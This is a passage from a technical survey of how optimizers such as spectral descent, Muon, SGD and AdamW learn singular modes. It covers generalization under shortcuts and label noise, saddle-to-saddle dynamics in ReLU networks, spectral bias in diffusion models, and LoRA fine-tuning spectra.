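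The third experiment used a two-layer transformer trained to continue sequences that step around a cycle of eight numbers. The training steps were 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and the test used the unseen step −2. The transformer trained with SGD predicted the test sequences almost as well as those with step 2, while the one trained with Muon did poorly. The SGD-trained transformer relied mainly on one attention head per layer, while the Muon-trained one used both heads more equally.

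SGD's success disappeared when cross-entropy replaced squared loss, or when the model had normalized layers, ordinary feedforward layers or lower-rank attention heads. Presenting the steps to Muon in a planned order did not help. Training the weights one head at a time helped AdamW learn the unseen step, though the result varied greatly with the learning rate. This supports the curriculum explanation, but the experiment is weak evidence about full-sized transformers, which normally have the components that removed the effect.

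### When every example has its own shortcut

Learning modes equally can also harm a classifier late in training. *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi, 2026) studies linear classification of matrix-valued inputs when some training labels are wrong. Each input is the sum of a low-rank signal, whose sign gives the true class, and a rank-one shortcut specific to that example. A classifier can use the shortcuts to memorize wrong labels, but the shortcuts don't help it classify new examples.

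The shortcuts have strength λ, and their input directions lie in a space of dimension K. At K = 1, all shortcuts share an input direction and form a single mode, while at the largest value, K = D, they spread over many modes. Braun and colleagues simulated both extremes with 100 examples, 45% wrong labels, D = 100,000 and shortcuts 125 times as strong as the signal. Spectral descent and gradient descent both fitted all the labels after one step. With shared shortcuts, spectral descent ended with almost perfect test accuracy and gradient descent was close to chance. With dispersed shortcuts, gradient descent was much better.

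A case with three examples, one of them mislabeled, shows why. Each example has its own shortcut of strength 2, perpendicular to the others, and the shared signal has strength 1. Let a be the classifier's strength in the signal mode and hᵢ its strength in the i-th shortcut mode. The margins are 2h₁ + a and 2h₂ + a for the correctly labeled examples, and 2h₃ − a for the mislabeled one.

Late in training, spectral descent maximizes the smallest margin for a given spectral norm. If that norm is 1, all three hᵢ can equal 1 at once. Any positive a would then reduce the mislabeled example's margin, making it the smallest, so the best a is zero and the classifier memorizes its examples and ignores the signal. Gradient descent instead limits the sum of squared strengths. A small positive a reduces the shortcut strength that the two correctly labeled examples need, which lowers this sum by more than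 the mislabeled example's stronger shortcut raises it. For margins of 1, the solution is a = 0.14, h₁ = h₂ = 0.43 and h₃ = 0.57, so the classifier still uses some of the signal.

When the shortcuts share one mode, the spectral norm limits their combined strength. Strengthening one then leaves less room for the others, as under the Frobenius norm, and the signal becomes useful again. Random dispersed shortcuts are not quite perpendicular, and their tiny overlaps leave spectral descent with a small signal component, proportional to λn/D for n examples.

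With dispersed shortcuts and a signal of Frobenius norm 1, gradient descent has lower test error than spectral descent when λ² is well above n but well below D. The logarithm of its test error is then of order −Dn/λ², compared with −n for spectral descent. When λ² is well above D, spectral descent is better again. Simulations at intermediate values of K showed a gradual transition between the two extremes.

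Stopping early avoids the problem. In the simulation with dispersed shortcuts, the signal's initial strength in the gradient is about 0.1, compared with 1.25 for each shortcut. A single spectral step raises the signal and every shortcut to the same strength, which is enough to fit every training label and classify new examples almost perfectly. With further training, the shortcuts keep growing while the signal stalls, and the formulas of Braun and colleagues give a final test error of about 40%.

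### Where the two sides agree

The experiments differ in where the useful information lies and in whether the data determine the matrix.

| Set-up | Useful information | Do the data fix the matrix? | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian classes, squared loss | Weak modes carry the rare classes | Yes | Spectral, before convergence only |
| Digits with a 99% reliable colour | Shape, in weaker modes | No | Muon, mostly early |
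| Digits with an extra pixel | Handwriting, stronger than a faint pixel | No | SGD, until the pixel is bright enough |
| Seven input and output domains | Strong modes shared by all pairs | No | SGD, at convergence |
| Dispersed shortcuts of moderate strength | A signal weaker than each shortcut | No | Gradient descent, late in training |

Most of these results are compatible. Methods that learn strong modes first do well when those modes generalize, and flattened updates do well when the weak modes matter. The pixel experiment shows both outcomes with the same network and task. When the data determine the matrix, the choice of method matters only if training stops early. The dispersed shortcuts are an exception. The useful mode there starts out weak, so equal growth helps at first, but the margin that spectral descent later maximizes harms generalization.

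Similar trade-offs appear with other optimizers. *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (2020) compared gradient descent with natural gradient descent, which corrects for curvature much as K-FAC does. On CIFAR-10 with wrong labels, gradient descent had the lower test error at the best stopping time for every noise level. On noise-free synthetic tasks, either method could do better, depending on how the target related to the network's starting weights.

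*Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) studies predictions that require several features at once and finds that speeding up the feature learned later helps. It does not conclude that removing the preference for simple solutions always improves generalization. In tests by Beneventano and colleagues, Muon had a lower validation loss than AdamW on a small language model, but AdamW did better on a small image transformer.

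Batch size complicates these comparisons because small batches can restore strongest-first learning in Muon, as *From Parallel to Sequential* shows. Vasudeva and colleagues kept this effect small in their main image tests by training on the full dataset or on batches of 2,048. But small batches do not always recover the shared solution. In the experiment with seven domains, spectral descent still failed on the unseen pairs with only 14 examples per batch.

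## Singular values measured in nonlinear networks

A network with nonlinear layers has no end-to-end matrix, so the mode equations do not apply to it directly. Researchers instead track other quantities that have modes, such as the weight matrix of one layer, the Jacobian at one input, or the variance of a generative model's outputs. In many of these, large modes outgrow small ones, but this is weak support for the equations because many other processes would produce a similar pattern. A measured exponent or growth law that matches the predicted one is much stronger evidence.

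### Weight matrices in practical networks

Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, tracked the weight matrices of an image classifier (VGG-16 on CIFAR-10), an image generator (a UNet on MNIST), a speech recognizer (an LSTM on LibriSpeech) and a language model (a transformer on Wikitext-103). The largest singular values grew disproportionately fast, and the effective rank of nearly every matrix fell. They define effective rank as the entropy of the singular values, normalized to sum to 1, divided by the matrix's full rank. Its maximum is 0.065 for a 64 × 64 matrix and 0.012 for a 512 × 512 one, so it is useful for tracking changes within one matrix but not for comparing matrices of different sizes.

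The growth pattern resembles that of deep linear networks, but the conditions assumed in the linear solutions did not hold. Unlike balanced layers, neighbouring layers in the four networks did not share singular vectors at the start of training. A weak overlap between their strongest singular vectors appeared early and then became more diffuse. Three of the four were also trained with AdamW rather than gradient descent. Yunis and colleagues conclude that the mechanism may differ from the one in the theory.

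They also found that the strongest singular vectors settled first. The linear theory would predict this, since strong modes reach their targets first. A simpler explanation, which holds for any optimizer, is that singular vectors turn faster when their singular values are close together, as the weaker singular values of a large matrix usually are.

Stronger weight decay lowered the effective rank further. Weight decay alone shrinks all singular values by the same percentage and leaves their ratios unchanged, so the drop must come from its combination with the gradient, which rebuilds only some modes. In a linear network under gradient flow, weight decay also makes any imbalance between layers decay exponentially. Strong weight decay aligned neighbouring layers in the transformer but had no comparable effect in the other three networks.

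The linear equations clearly cannot explain one of their experiments. A fully connected network fitted CIFAR-10 perfectly with either true or random labels, but its middle layers had a much higher effective rank with random labels than with true ones. A balanced linear network with ten outputs has rank at most ten in every layer, and it could not memorize the random labels.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues had already reported in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (2023) that the difference between a transformer's trained and initial weights gains rank step by step. They proved this for diagonal weight matrices and a small initialization, and observed it without these restrictions. Their result is compatible with a falling effective rank of the full weight matrix. A random initial matrix has many singular values of similar size. As training adds strong modes one after another,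 the rank of the difference rises, while a few modes increasingly dominate the full matrix.

### Saddle-to-saddle learning with nonlinear units

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extend the saddle-to-saddle picture to layers that add up the contributions of separate units, such as neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients and stay identical, so the layer acts as if it had one unit fewer. ReLU units with proportional weights also stay proportional. A wide network can therefore follow the path of a narrower one until it reaches a point where the narrower network would stop, which is typically a saddle of the wide network. Each later stage adds effective units, which raises the rank in linear networks, the number of kinks in ReLU networks,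 and the number of active heads in self-attention.

For units that are linear in their first-layer weights, they calculate how clearly the first stage of learning separates from later stages. If the weights start at size ε and the two largest signals are s₁ and s₂, then when the strongest mode reaches a size of about 1, the second strongest is at about ε^(1−s₂/s₁). With ε = 0.001, this is 0.006 for signals of 4 and 1, but 0.5 for signals of 1 and 0.9. The calculation also applies to some nonlinear networks, because the inputs may first pass through any fixed nonlinear function.

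In linear self-attention and networks with squared activations, units grow at different times for a different reason. A unit's growth rate depends on its own size even when it is tiny, so the unit with the largest initial weights can grow large first. This produces sparse weights, with a few large units and the rest near zero, whereas unequal signals produce low-rank weights. In small examples of six architectures, training first approached a saddle that one unit could represent and then reached a two-unit solution. Zhang and colleagues prove that the saddles and the paths between them exist, but their argument that training follows these paths is partly heuristic.

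Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, analyse how deep ReLU networks leave the saddle at zero. Multiplying all the weights of an L-layer network without biases by a positive number a multiplies its output by a^L. If the weights grow along a fixed direction, their scale therefore obeys

da/dt = s a^(L−1),

where s is the escape speed. This is exactly the early equation for a balanced linear mode, with the escape speed in place of the signal strength.

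They prove that in the fastest escape direction, sufficiently deep layers are close to rank one. In layer ℓ, all singular values except the largest contribute at most a fraction

8c/(√ℓ − c)

of the sum of squares, where c depends on the data, the gradient and the escape speed. The bound is loose. If the escape speed is half the upper limit set by the norms of the data and the gradient, c is about 2.4, and the fraction drops below 1 only after layer 449.

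Their experiment trained a six-layer network on MNIST. After the network left the first saddle, one singular value dominated each layer, most clearly in layers 4 to 6, and a second became dominant towards the end of training. This agrees with the theorem's conclusion, but the theorem does not predict it here, because six layers are far too few for the bound to be informative.

The first escape can have rank above one in some layers. For eight evenly spaced points on a circle with gradients of alternating sign, the fastest rank-one escape in a three-layer ReLU network has speed 0.41. An escape with a rank-two first layer has speed 0.5, and training reached it more often in wider networks. These data would give a linear network no signal, because the alternating contributions cancel.

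### Separate modes without balanced layers

At a given input, the Jacobian of a ReLU network is the product of its weight matrices, with the rows of inactive units set to zero. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* studies such products when the pattern of active units is fixed. If these masked matrices are balanced, the singular values of their product obey the same equation as in a deep linear network, and the paper argues that depth can replace the balance condition.

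In a product of ℓ random layers, the k-th singular value is roughly e^(γₖℓ + δₖ), where γₖ differs from mode to mode. The ratio between neighbouring singular values therefore grows exponentially with depth. A matrix that stretches one direction far more than the others largely determines the output direction of the strongest mode, whatever moderate matrix comes before it. Partial products then share their leading singular vectors with the whole product. If the scaling and the alignment both persist during training, the modes approximately follow

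dσₖ/dt = −e^((2+2/L)δₖ) L σₖ^(2−2/L) uₖᵀ∇ℓ(J)vₖ,

where J is the Jacobian and ∇ℓ(J) is the gradient of the loss with respect to it.

Only the first factor is new, but it can change the order in which modes are learned because δₖ can differ between them. With ten layers, a difference of 0.5 in δₖ changes the relative speed of two modes by a factor of 3.

The paper's experiments support the two assumptions. In random products of width 128, an index of alignment between the whole product and its later half rose from 0.26 with two layers to 0.84 with 20. In a ten-layer network with fixed gates, training on MNIST strengthened the alignment, and the logarithms of the singular values still changed almost linearly with depth. But the paper calls its assumptions "deliberately strong" and doesn't prove that they persist during training. In an ordinary ReLU network, which units are active also depends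 on the input and the current weights.

### A predicted exponent for diffusion models

Diffusion models generate data by removing noise step by step. In *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics*, Wang and Pehlevan (2025) use linear theory to predict when such a model learns each principal direction of its data. A linear denoiser is trained with squared loss to map noisy data to clean data. Suppose the data have mean zero and variance λ in some direction, and the noise has variance ν². The input variance is λ + ν², the input-output correlation is λ, and the target is λ/(λ + ν²). The data are jointly diagonalizable whatever their distribution, so each mode follows its own equation if the start is aligned.

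Generated samples depend on the denoisers at all noise levels. Wang and Pehlevan combined these denoisers and found that the time to learn a direction's variance is roughly proportional to 1/λ, with either one or two layers. They then trained nonlinear networks and recorded when the variance of generated samples in each direction reached the geometric mean of its initial and final values. The table gives the exponent α in the fitted law, time ∝ λ^(−α). It lists separate values for rising and falling variance because some directions started with too little variance and others with too much.

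| Network and data | α, rising variance | α, falling variance | Time ratio for a tenth of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear theory | about 1 | about 1 | about 10 |
| Fully connected, 512-dimensional Gaussian data | 1.05 | 1.13 | 11 and 13 |
| Fully connected, photographs of faces | 0.48 | 0.35 | 3.0 and 2.2 |
| Convolutional, photographs of faces | about 0 | about 0 | about 1 |

The Gaussian result is a meaningful test because the theory predicts the exponent and the network had nonlinear activations, residual connections and a standard random initialization. But it cannot distinguish the one-layer equation from the two-layer equation, because both predict an exponent near 1. The results from the fully connected network trained on faces confirm the predicted order of learning but not the predicted timing.

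In the convolutional network, all the directions with rising variance emerged together. Wang and Pehlevan suggest this happens because a local filter affects many directions of the full image at once. Networks with 4 channels learned the directions in a clearer order than those with 128, which learned them almost simultaneously. Modes can therefore rise together without an optimizer that flattens the gradient.

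### LoRA under Muon and AdamW

Fine-tuning with LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is closer to the two-factor model because the low-rank correction it trains, AB, is a product of two matrices. However, the surrounding network is nonlinear and the correction's target is unknown.

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-Base (125 million parameters) to classify sentence sentiment and the larger LLaMA-3.2-1B to follow instructions. They added a rank-8 correction AB to each attention query and value matrix and tracked the singular values of AB. With Muon, all eight values grew nearly evenly in every correction, and the effective rank stayed close to 8. With AdamW, the pattern varied from matrix to matrix, and in some the larger values grew faster than the smaller ones.

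Effective rank, here the exponential of the entropy, is not very sensitive to moderate differences between singular values. Eight values evenly spaced from 2 to 1 have an effective rank of 7.8, but their stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square, is only 4.7. An effective rank near 8 therefore rules out dominance by a few modes, but the largest value can still be twice the smallest.

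The even growth matches the theorem on separately updated factors. In linear simulations with two to five factors, Kang and colleagues confirmed that the singular values grow like time raised to the power of the number of factors. The language-model measurements do not test whether the modes with the smallest targets finish first, because the targets are unknown.

In small-batch simulations of linear models, the strongest modes went back to growing first. This did not happen in the RoBERTa runs, even though their batches had only 16 sentences. One likely reason is that the gradient of a rank-8 factor needs only eight independent directions to reach full rank, and the many words in 16 sentences can supply them. Momentum also averages out some of the noise.

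Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, found a similar contrast in Llama 2-7B with rank-8 corrections, after training on mathematics, code or general instructions. They measured the stable rank of each correction's two factors separately, not of their product. It was about 6 to 7 with Muon and 3 to 5 with Adam. If the factors were aligned and balanced, the product's singular values would be the squares of theirs, and so less even. For example, if each factor had one larger value, seven equal smaller ones and a stable rank of 6.5, the product's stable rank would be 5.3.

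The initialization also affects these numbers. One factor starts at zero, but the other starts as a wide random matrix, whose singular values are already nearly equal. For example, an 8 × 4,096 Gaussian matrix has a stable rank of about 7.3. A high stable rank for this factor under Muon may therefore mean only that training kept its singular values nearly equal. The factor that starts at zero gives better evidence because its whole spectrum comes from training.

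Qu and colleagues also pretrained two language models with 561 million parameters, one with Muon and one with Adam. The attention weights of the Muon model had a higher stable rank than those of the Adam model throughout training. This extends the contrast to full weight matrices, but these are not products of two trained factors, as in the theorem.

In the Llama 2-7B experiments, the more even LoRA spectra made little difference to accuracy. Models fine-tuned with Muon and with Adam both solved about 59.6% of the mathematics test problems. On code, the Muon models solved 29.5% and the Adam models 27.9%, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 1.4 percentage points over three runs.
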